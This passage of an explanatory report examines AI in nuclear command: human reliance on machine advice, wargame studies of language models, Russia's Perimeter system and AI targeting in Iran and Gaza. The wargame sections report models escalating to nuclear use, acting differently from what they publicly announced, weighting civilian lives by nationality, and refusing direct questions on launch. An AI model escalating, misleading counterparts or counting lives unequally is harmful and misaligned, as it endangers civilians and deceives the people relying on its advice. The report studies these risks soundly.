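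General warnings seem to work less well than particular experience. The Australian trainees knew that labels could be wrong and made no measurable use of any of them, including the correct ones. A warning that a system is fallible does not help someone decide whether it is wrong this time. The workshop tried something more specific in its simulation. The second round added deepfakes, cyber disruptions and AI-generated misinformation. The third kept these and added software that pointed out moments when bias could enter the discussion, without recommending anything. Pogrebna and Paul do not report any measurement of the difference between the rounds. Every group also played them in the same order, so any improvement in the third could have come from practice.

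The evidence that training helps is suggestive but mixed. Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as comparable civilians, but they were not randomly assigned to West Point, so the difference may not be due to training. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a moderate background in AI relied on it more than people with almost none, so a short introductory course could increase reliance before it improved judgement. However, they compared different people at one moment and did not follow anyone as they learned. Measuring officers' decisions before and after a course would be a much better test.

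The Israeli study provides the best evidence for showing people more information, and it is the only one of these experiments that tested this remedy on a large number of serving or trained military personnel. But Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that very simple or very hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. Getting users to question the output and check it independently helped most. This agrees with the experience of 1979 and 1980, when officers checked NORAD's computers against the sensors.

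Each of these remedies makes people trust advice either more or less, but a useful remedy should lead them to accept more of the correct advice and less of the wrong advice. To test for this, researchers have to include both kinds of advice and count only the cases in which it contradicts the person's first answer. Horowitz and Kahn came closest to doing this when they analysed whether people's changes were improvements. For nuclear warning, the advice would also have to be wrong as rarely as it would be in service, because people learn to expect errors from a machine that errs half the time.

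### Judging consequences

Most of this evidence is about identifying objects. In the aircraft experiments, the AI identified an object, and participants' mistakes harmed no one. The Australian study added a decision to shoot, but the rules of engagement set the response to each identification, so the trainees had little to weigh. These experiments are useful evidence about radar operators and satellite analysts, who also have to identify what they see.

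Burga's participants judged how probable an attack was, as warning teams do in the first minutes, and then decided whether to strike. Because their decisions depended heavily on that probability, his results are better evidence about whether a machine can convince people that war is coming than about whether it changes how they value the lives on the other side.

Only the Israeli study varied the harm that a decision would cause and measured whether this changed how people treated the machine. They were more cautious when the harm was greater, which is mildly reassuring about how military officers respond to the risk of civilian deaths. But these were conventional strikes, in which the harm was limited and nobody had to act within a few minutes to save the country's missiles.

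Even careful judgement of each case may not limit the total harm. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts find a hundred lawful targets in a year and an AI finds fifty in a day, or about 18,000 a year. An officer who approved every human-selected target and only half of the AI's would still approve around ninety times as many strikes with the AI. This difference in volume matters a great deal in a conventional war and much less for a decision that a president would make once, though a conventional war fought at that pace could start a nuclear crisis.

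None of these experiments gave participants an AI's estimate of how many people a nuclear strike would kill or how the enemy would respond. The aircraft experiments suggest that people rely on advice most when they have little confidence in their own judgement. Almost nobody has an independent estimate of the deaths from a strike on missile silos. A president would therefore probably accept an AI's figure, including any error, much more readily than an officer would accept its account of what satellites had detected.

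## How AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises

If a president would accept a machine's estimate of the consequences almost unchecked, it matters whether the machine tends towards escalation or restraint. The machine could well be a large language model, an AI system trained on enormous amounts of text that can answer questions, write estimates and recommend actions. A model that readily suggests nuclear threats might put one on a list of options where a cautious adviser would not. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). But he added that such models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions.

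### The first wargames

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, by having them run invented countries. Eight AI-run nations went through a fourteen-day crisis and chose among 27 actions, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' choices.

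Later work has confirmed the unpredictability more clearly than the aggression. A 2025 study found similar escalation in twelve newer models, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). But George Mason University's National Security Institute (NSI) found the opposite in *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a game about Taiwan. Its AI-run American security council signalled that it wanted to minimise confrontation, while the human council seemed readier to fight. The players acting as China attacked two Taiwanese-held island groups when they faced the AI and backed down when they faced the humans. Those players were Americans guessing at Chinese behaviour, so this is weak evidence about China, but it suggests that a restrained adviser is not always safer.

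### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves. Each model led one of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had 1,944 warheads and a small army, and the other had 347 warheads and a huge army.

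Every turn, each model wrote an assessment of the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then publicly announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The thirty possible actions ran from complete surrender through conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. Payne gave each action a number up to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. To imitate accidents at the nuclear levels, the program sometimes replaced a model's choice with an action one to three steps higher and told only that model.

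The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Nine games had no stated deadline and could run for up to forty turns. In the other twelve, the models were told that the game would stop after 12 to 20 turns and that whoever held more territory would win.

### What the 95 per cent counts

News reports mostly reduced the study to one figure, 95 per cent, but they disagree about what it measures. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it for signalling in the headline, for threats of nuclear strikes in the first sentence, and for the use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in a quotation from Payne. The paper itself gives these results:

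| What happened | Ladder level | How often |
|---|---|---|
| At least one side signalled, for example by announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" | 125 or above | All 21 games |
| Both sides signalled | 125 or above | 95% of games |
| At least one side reached "tactical use" | 450 or above | 95% of games |
| At least one side reached the level of threatening to destroy cities | 850 or above | 76% of games |
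| One side launched an all-out nuclear attack | 1,000 | Three times, twice because of the accident rule |

The figure of 95 per cent for tactical use is slightly too high, because it counts every action at level 450 or above as use, including two (850 and 950) that are only threats. Payne reports three threats of a strategic strike made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Even if all three came in separate games without nuclear use, at least 17 of the 21 games saw nuclear use, so the true share is between 81 and 95 per cent. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts tactical use at about 75 per cent, which is probably the average of the three models' rates (86 per cent for Claude, 79 for Gemini and 64 for GPT-5.2).

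### How the models played and what they wrote about consequences

Claude won every game against the other models that had no deadline. It usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but went further than it had announced once the crisis became nuclear. In 10 of its 14 games it escalated to exactly 850, the threat against cities, and it never launched an all-out attack. Gemini did what it had announced only half the time. It was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which the enemy was supposedly about to strike.

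GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. Without one, it reached level 450 in only 17 per cent of its games and lost every game against another model, partly because its opponents adapted to its weak retaliation. With a deadline, it reached that level in every game and won 75 per cent of them.

The models could describe the dangers well. In the scenario about an imminent enemy strike, Claude wrote that the intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it might cause the nuclear exchange Claude was trying to prevent. This is close to Petrov's problem, and Claude opened cautiously. In another game it wrote "I may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened the enemy's cities in the same turn. GPT-5.2 planned strikes "strictly limited to military targets", but the accident rule turned its choice into an attack on population centres. Payne found that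 the models mostly discussed nuclear use as a tool and that even GPT-5.2, the most careful about targets, never expressed horror.

A model can therefore state the consequences correctly and still choose an action that ignores them, much as a person can. Its written reasoning may also not show why it made a choice. The models had to write their assessments before they chose, which makes it more likely that the reasoning affected their choices, but Payne acknowledges that this does not prove it did.

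### What the rules rewarded

None of the models chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, which Payne calls "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". The scoring partly explains this, because a model lost territory when it chose a lower action than its opponent, and territory decided the winner. The rules counted military losses but not civilian deaths, so a model that gave ground moved closer to losing and got no credit for the millions of lives a real leader might save by doing the same.

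Some of the instructions also pushed towards nuclear use. The instructions for one scenario said that the side that struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant "total annihilation". Those for another said that the nuclear taboo existed for good reason but that "all options must be considered" when the nation faced destruction. Both scenarios had deadlines, so GPT-5.2's behaviour could have changed because of the deadline, the wording or both. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate them.

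Payne's best reply is that all three models played under the same rules and behaved very differently, so their own tendencies must matter. That is right, but it shows only that the models respond differently to pressure, not how they would behave without it.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) used a game with less pressure than Payne's. The AI players led two nuclear powers in a border dispute, set their own goals and described their moves freely. They avoided war, and avoided it again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and changed both the goals and the format from Payne's game, so they don't claim to know which change mattered.

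Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame the training data in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026). They argue that models learn from a literature full of threats and resolve, with much less on how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public statements, because deterrence requires it. The two explanations are compatible, since an instruction to win could prompt a model to draw on what it learned about winning from its training texts.

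Panda and Reddie also object that games between models provide data about models, not people. This is a strong objection to using such games to predict how leaders would behave. It matters much less here, because anyone planning to use a model as an adviser needs to know how the model behaves.

### Asking for advice instead of a move

Payne's models played leaders, whereas a decision aid would advise one. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to advice. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 are about escalation in a crisis, and there are 25 on each of three other subjects: arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons.

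In the escalation scenarios, a model recommends one of five responses: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers made each of the nine nuclear-armed states the decision-maker in turn, and asked every question five times with the options in random order. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers in all. The benchmark has no correct answers, so the score is how often a model picks each option.

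The models recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together made up between 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE and 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. A model's behaviour in a crisis predicted its other answers poorly. For example, Claude was among the least forceful models in escalation but declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

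The models often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. An official who asked once would have no way of knowing that asking again might have produced a very different recommendation.

The advice also depended on which state the model was advising. The models picked a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike raised the rate by at most about 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues point out that differences between states may be reasonable, since some states threaten early nuclear use. The benchmark did not test whether the same leaning affects a model's forecasts of North Korean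 behaviour. If it does, an American president could receive an exaggerated estimate of the chance of attack.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a much cruder problem. Each advised a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a board game against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons. A launch guaranteed victory with no retaliation, and the instructions never mentioned civilians. GPT-5.2 and three other models launched in at least 83 per cent of runs in every version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English when the two sides were level, and in 40 per cent when its side was going to win anyway.

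In Japanese, those figures fell to 17 per cent and zero. The language of the reasoning seems to matter more than the language of the question. In a separate test, where Claude's side was already winning and the question was in English, Claude launched in 93 per cent of runs when Touchent told it to reason in English and 37 per cent when he told it to reason in Japanese. In thirty ordinary English runs from that winning position, Claude launched in 1 of the 13 where its reasoning used words such as "civilians" or "genocide", and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. Survey participants who wrote about the deaths of innocent people also rarely chose a strike. We cannot tell in either case whether thinking about the dead caused the restraint.

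Touchent's result still matters for anyone building a decision aid. American and Japanese officials could ask the same model about the same crisis in their own languages and receive different advice, with no reason to suspect that the language caused the difference.

### From a game to a real crisis

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the larger studies, which makes it possible to compare the same model under different conditions.

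| Test | Task for GPT-5.2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state through up to 40 turns | Reached level 450 in 17% of games |
| Payne, with deadline | Hold more territory when time runs out | Reached level 450 in every game |
| Touchent, in English | Advise leaders who expect to win and face no retaliation | Launched in every run |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses, with nothing to win | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

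A model that almost never recommends nuclear use in one test might recommend it every time in another, so the headline figures from these games are poor predictions of what a model would advise a president in a real crisis.

Models probably also behave differently when they know the situation is fictional. Several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when Touchent asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, and he got answers only by presenting the decision as a move in an academic game. This suggests that games can bring out choices that a model would not offer in reply to a serious question. A refusal would be safer than a casual recommendation to launch, but it would not help a president who needed an estimate.

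Some of the games' artificial features could also be present in real use. A military could easily tell a decision aid to protect the missile force or prevail in a conflict, as League and Dawson told one of their players, and a missile warning comes with a deadline. If GPT-5.2's behaviour in Payne's games was a response to deadlines, the model could look cautious throughout peacetime testing and become much more aggressive in the half hour when someone needed it. Testers would have to include deadlines and realistic military instructions to detect this.

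Companies have replaced all three models that Payne used, so newer ones need testing. In a blog post, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) informally tested some later models. In one scenario, a strike would save 1,000 civilians and kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Iranian. Claude Opus 5.5, from the same company, did not show this pattern. The test had few runs and little variety, so it is weak evidence about either model, but it gives a reason to check whether a newer AI adviser would count all lives equally.

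### When a person makes the decision

No published study seems to have given human players a real language model's advice in a simulated nuclear crisis and compared their decisions with those of players without it. Burga came closest, but he wrote his AI's assessments himself, so his experiment measured how people respond to a machine, not what a model would tell them. Jensen and colleagues list decisions made jointly by people and models as future work. In the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), Peter Rautenbach suggests using experimental wargames to study the effects of decision aids.

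Related projects have put people and models in the same game. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game in which a Russian side run by AI put sustained pressure on players from NATO countries. The AI did not advise the players. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), in the CIA's journal, describes wargames in which intelligence officers use AI assistants in simulated future work and say what helps. Their feedback could improve the assistants, but showing whether the assistants changed anyone's decisions would require a comparison group.

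We can't predict what a leader advised by a model would do just by combining the model's leanings with what we know about how people rely on advice. A leader who listens to a machine mainly when it agrees with them, as groups in the European Leadership Network's workshop tended to, might gain little from a model that usually recommends restraint. An inconsistent model could be more dangerous, because a leader who already wanted to threaten nuclear use could keep asking until it agreed.

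## Machines that could launch by themselves

An automated launch system is one that, once someone has switched it on, could start a nuclear launch or pass on the order for one with little or no further human decision. The best-known example is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built and Western writers call the Dead Hand. Soviet planners feared a strike that would kill the country's leaders and cut their links to the missile forces before anyone could order retaliation. In the 1970s they began work on a way to get the order through even if that happened.

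### How Perimeter works

When the warning system reports an attack, the leaders can start the process by issuing the preliminary command, which launches nothing by itself. Podvig (2026) explains in *Is the Dead Hand back?* that command centres may then issue the launch order themselves if they lose contact with the leadership and have firm evidence of an attack.

The system uses sensors for radiation, ground tremors and air pressure to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that if the sensors detect an explosion, the system checks whether it still has a link to the leadership. If the link is down, the system treats the leaders as dead, and authority to launch passes to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

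On an order from the bunker, command missiles take off carrying radio transmitters instead of warheads. They fly across the country for about half an hour, broadcasting the launch order, and any surviving silo missiles launch without their crews doing anything. Later versions can also send the order to mobile missiles, submarines and bombers.

The Soviet military tested this chain on 13 November 1984. *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) reports that a radio station near Moscow sent the order to a communications rocket. The rocket took off and relayed the order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a test range in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked two launches forty minutes apart, which looked like an ordinary test. Perimeter entered service two months later.

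### Whether a person still decides

Blair's article made Perimeter public, describing it as a "doomsday machine" in which a small team carried out some mechanical steps and everything else was automatic. His source was Colonel Valery Yarynich, who had worked on Soviet nuclear command. According to Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?*, Yarynich later clarified that people in the bunker made the final decision.

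A memorandum by Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Soviet Communist Party's defence industry department, supports Yarynich. Belyakov complained that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation had not received enough attention. Under that proposal, the leaders would have switched the system to automatic when war seemed imminent and officially told the adversary that they had done so. Belyakov would have had no reason to complain if Perimeter had already worked that way.

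The argument resumed in September 2026. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) used procurement records to show that between 2018 and 2024 the Russian military bought enough steel for three Eiffel Towers, and more than 600 kilometres of cable, for a command bunker inside a mountain in the Urals. Podvig accepts that Russia upgraded the bunker but says that it never deactivated the system. His account is better supported, because Adevărul's *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei* quotes the commander of Russia's missile forces saying in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty.

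Viktor Khalin, a retired general who worked on the upgrade, wrote that Russia can now retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. In the automated mode an officer makes the final decision, while in the automatic mode the launch goes ahead once the conditions are met. Podvig replies that this capability existed in the 1980s. Khalin describes what the equipment can do, and no public evidence shows that Russia or the Soviet Union has ever put the system into automatic mode.

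If an officer's job is to turn a key when a red light comes on, Podvig also doubts that it matters much whether the officer turns it or the signal that triggers the light goes straight to the lock. Khodorkovsky, a prominent opponent of the Kremlin, thinks the difference is enormous, because a person can hesitate and check again.

When a fault sent a mistaken preliminary command in the 1970s, officers at nearly every command centre recognised the error. But that was in peacetime, with no other signs of war. An officer in the bunker would already know that a nuclear weapon had exploded and that Moscow was not answering, and so would have much less reason to suspect a mistake. Podvig is therefore probably right that this officer adds little protection against false alarms. The officer would, however, be the only person left who could ask whether killing millions of people would still achieve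 anything, though nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone expects the officer to do so.

### Deciding in advance

With Perimeter, a leader judges the consequences once, when issuing the preliminary command, before knowing whether the alarm comes from a computer fault, a single stray missile or an all-out attack. If the conditions for launch are later met, the leader will probably be dead. In automatic mode, nobody would judge the consequences at the moment of launch.

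This arrangement had the advantage of demanding much less of a frightened leader than the American procedure does. According to Gennady Khromov, who worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission, an order to retaliate could go out only after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, so a false alarm would launch nothing. Podvig reproduces Khromov's notes on his blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019).

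Waiting for explosions is a strong safeguard against false alarms, because sunlight on clouds cannot set off a seismic sensor. It works less well against a real event that could be mistaken for a larger attack. Podvig thinks the system could probably cope with an accidental launch of a few missiles without retaliating. That seems right if the leaders survive and stay in contact, since they could hold back. But a single accidental warhead on Moscow might explode and cut the link at the same time. If the leaders had already issued the preliminary command, both conditions would be met, and the Americans would have no one to explain the accident to.

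American presidents have also made this decision in advance. Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These commanders could still decide not to retaliate, as could a British submarine captain whose letter of last resort left the choice to him.

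Podvig worries more about automation at the start of the process, when officers assess the warning and leaders decide whether to issue the preliminary command. An earlier version of *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it mainly information that fitted what they already believed about American aggression. Its output contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise. Leaders could activate Perimeter because of a program like that, and Perimeter's sensors would correct the mistake only if no weapon exploded.

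### A proposal for an American system

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks in 2019 that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". As Schwartz and Horowitz present the argument, new hypersonic missiles, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond, so a surprise attack might disable the American command system before the president could order a response. If retaliation were automatic, an enemy would gain nothing by killing the president. A president who trusted the system would also have less reason to launch early on an uncertain warning.

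Whether a president would be under less pressure depends on what triggers the machine. If it launches only after nuclear explosions, as Perimeter does, it cannot save the silo missiles, so the president still has the same deadline for launching them. A machine that launched on a warning could save them, but it would be relying on the kind of evidence that was wrong in 1979 and 1980, without the officers who caught the errors.

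The proposal is stronger as a way to ensure some retaliation. But with submarines on patrol, the weak point is getting an order to them. More durable communications, or a clear rule about who gives the order if the president is dead, would help and still leave the decision to a person.

Schwartz and Horowitz set out the general objections to automating nuclear systems. One is that automated systems fail in ways their designers did not expect. Flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX caused two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019, although Boeing had every reason to make it safe and far more data on flying than anyone has on nuclear war.

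Hackers could also try to trigger a launch, or could block one and so remove the certainty of retaliation that justified the system. In Schneider and colleagues' wargame, many of the players who had a way into the enemy's nuclear command system used it. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with that access went on to launch a nuclear attack. The American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's Natanz nuclear plant showed that keeping a system off the internet is not enough to protect it.

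A fast machine might also leave no time to reconsider a launch, and the deaths from a mistaken one could not be reversed. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market in minutes, though the market later recovered.

These objections show that nobody would be in a position to stop a machine that went wrong. They do not prove that a machine would go wrong more often than people, who also make mistakes and can be deceived by hackers. Even among writers who see benefits in nuclear uses of AI, most do not support automatic launch. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams argue that AI can strengthen nuclear stability, but they want a person to make every decision about using the weapons.

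### Why a machine's threat might be more believable

A threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack is easy to believe, provided somebody is left to order it. A threat to use nuclear weapons first is harder to believe. The leader clearly could carry it out, but doing so against another nuclear power would probably lead to the destruction of the leader's own country. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann conclude from the historical record that this is why nuclear blackmail rarely works.

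The economist Thomas Schelling answered this with the example of two climbers roped together, one of whom wants something from the other. A threat to jump is hard to believe, because both would die. But if the climber making the threat moves towards the edge, the chance that both will fall by accident goes up, and the other may give in. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an automated launch system takes this idea further. Unless programmed to, a computer does not consider the consequences of carrying out a threat, so an enemy cannot count on it to hold back.

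The argument that an automatic launch system can frighten an enemy into concessions depends on the enemy believing that the system is on and that nobody can turn it off. A leader could announce such a system and secretly keep a way to turn it off. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a public test or an explicit statement could make the leader's claim more convincing. Belyakov's memorandum proposed telling the adversary about the system. The system that entered service in 1985 was secret, so it could not have frightened anyone into concessions.

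A more believable threat is also not always a more effective one. Suppose *p* is the chance of a nuclear attack if the enemy crosses the line, *a* is the chance of one by accident if it does not, *D* is the damage and *C* is the cost of giving way. An enemy who calculates should back down only if

(*p* − *a*) × *D* > *C*

Automation probably raises *p*, but it may raise *a* as well. If both rise by the same amount, giving way brings no more safety than before.

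### The Estonia experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz registered their predictions in advance and tested the argument in three experiments. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Russia's AI would launch automatically if its warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. The other version involved no automation. In both, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order.

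The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the British public, and the second, in February 2024, had about 1,060. Each person read one of the two threats. The second experiment dropped a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, because that wording might have exaggerated the effect. In October 2024, 117 members of parliament read both threats in random order.

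| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | Members of parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of a Russian nuclear attack if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Higher | No significant change (38.5% to 39.1%) |
| Willingness to cross the line | Lower; strong opposition rose from 10.9% to 20% | Slightly lower, not significant | Support about 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of an accidental attack if NATO does not cross it | Up over 13 points | Higher | No significant change (26.3% to 28.2%) |

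All three experiments give the theory some support, but they support different parts of it. Members of the public consistently found the automated threat more believable, though it clearly changed what they wanted to do in only one of the two samples. Members of parliament did not find it more believable, but the share who would have defied it was nine points lower, or about ten people in a group of 117.

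Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the politicians' answers. Members of parliament may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The original argument was that a machine would be more likely to carry out the threat. Neither explanation relies on that, and the experiment tested neither.

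The public's answers also look odd under the formula. In the first experiment, automation raised people's estimate of the chance of attack after crossing the line by about 12 points, and of the chance of an accident without crossing it by about 13. By these estimates, crossing the line added no more danger than before, but people became less willing to do it. They may have assumed that giving way would end the crisis and get the machine switched off, or the word "automatic" may have frightened them. They also answered the two questions separately and may not have meant the numbers to fit together.

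Members of parliament put the chance of a nuclear attack at 34.3 per cent after a vague warning from Putin and 38.5 per cent after an explicit nuclear threat. Automating the threat added less than a percentage point to that, so a leader could get most of this small increase without building an automated system.

The imaginary Russian system is also far more dangerous than Perimeter. It launches nuclear weapons first, in response to conventional weapons and based on the warning system alone, whereas Perimeter launches only after nuclear explosions. The results are therefore weak evidence of how people would respond to a system that only retaliates.

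### Whether leaders understand the risk

Participants' belief in the threat does not show that leaders understand the risk of making one. The experiments put participants in the position of the side being threatened, so they measured what a leader might gain from automation. To understand the risk, a leader would need some idea of how often the machine would fail and what would happen if the enemy defied the threat. In the first experiment, between 42 and 47 per cent of the public still wanted to use missiles or aircraft against the Russian forces. If NATO had done so, the machine would have started the nuclear war that Putin presumably hoped to avoid by making the threat.

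The politicians' answers about accidents are the closest thing to evidence of how leaders see the danger, although the question was about a Russian machine, not one of their own. Unlike the public, the politicians did not think automation made an accident significantly more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been more confident that a government would test such a system properly, and that leaders may therefore be slightly less reluctant to adopt one than some people expect. Nobody knows the real failure rate of an automatic launch system, so we cannot say whether the politicians or the public were closer to right.

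Soviet leaders received a proposal for automatic launch and did not adopt it. They may have understood the danger, or they may hardly have considered the proposal, since Belyakov complained that it had not received enough attention.

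## AI already used in military command, and what governments have promised

No public evidence shows that any government has let a machine launch nuclear weapons on its own. But armed forces do use AI decision aids to choose targets in conventional wars, with a person approving each strike. Most nuclear powers have promised that a person will also decide on any nuclear strike, and these wars are the closest available evidence of how that promise might work in practice.

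### Maven in the war with Iran

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used software to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the data company Palantir has since developed it into the Maven Smart System, which combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications in one picture of the battlefield. A commander can click on a target and get suggestions for which unit should attack it, with which weapons and by what route. In late 2024 the system gained Claude, Anthropic's language model. Commanders could then ask for a list of targets such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance, and get a new list minutes after a strike.

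The United States began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, according to media reports cited by Al-Monitor (2026). By 28 March the total had passed 11,000, according to U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 over the first 38 days, an average of about one every four minutes.

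The speed of the strikes doesn't prove that nobody could have checked the targets. Spending half an hour on each of the first day's 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which 42 officers could do in one twelve-hour shift. Planners had probably also chosen many of those targets before the war. The military has not released figures on how many people reviewed targets, how long they took or how often they rejected one, so outsiders can't judge how well the targets were checked.

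DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the campaign, as saying that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He also said that AI tools had cut tasks from hours or days to seconds. Cooper did not name the tools, but the Pentagon's chief AI officer described Maven's work a day later, at a Palantir conference. The claim that Maven and Claude suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and priorities, comes from the Washington Post's unnamed sources, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. The military clearly used Maven, but it is much less certain how many of the targets Maven found.

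On the first day an American cruise missile hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show that it had long since become a school. Accounts differ on AI's part in the strike. Klare reports a preliminary assessment by Central Command that the site went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed human error.

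Both accounts could be true, since an out-of-date map would mislead a person as easily as a program. A reviewer could have caught the mistake only by checking the map against another source, such as a recent photograph. Maven saves commanders a lot of work by merging eight or nine sources into one display, but the merging may also hide the kind of disagreement between sources that made NORAD's officers suspicious in 1980.

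The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which had refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Anthropic is suing, and the Pentagon has recruited other companies, including OpenAI, to replace it. Anything officers learned about when to doubt Claude may not apply to the models that replace it, because language models behaved very differently from one another in simulated crises.

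### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's army has used two well-known targeting systems in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings and other sites to attack. Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, said in 2023 that Gospel produced 100 targets a day, in a territory where analysts had previously found about 50 a year. The army said it aimed for a complete match between the machine's recommendation and an analyst's own identification. A match is good evidence only if the analyst reaches a view before seeing the recommendation, or at least uses different information.

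Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an investigation that the magazine +972 and the Hebrew website Local Call published in April 2024. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to make sure it was a man. By their account, the army let officers rely on the list after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90 per cent correct.

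The army disputes this. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack. It also said that the army did not use AI to identify terrorists and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the officers are right, one person working at that speed could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of those people did not belong on it, and a check that the target was male would have caught few of them. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the army's records. The two accounts may differ because the army described its rules, while the officers described what they did under pressure.

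The officers' account seems to conflict with *Black Box Warfare*, in which Israeli personnel approved fewer strikes when the information came from an AI. But participants in that experiment could decide how far to trust the AI, while the officers say their commanders in Gaza had already decided that for them.

### Attacking missiles before they launch

Military planners draw a missile's flight as a line running from left to right, so "left of launch" means action against a missile before anyone fires it. An attacker can bomb launchers, jam or hack the systems that control them, or sabotage parts before assembly. Interceptors work "right of launch", after the missile is in the air.

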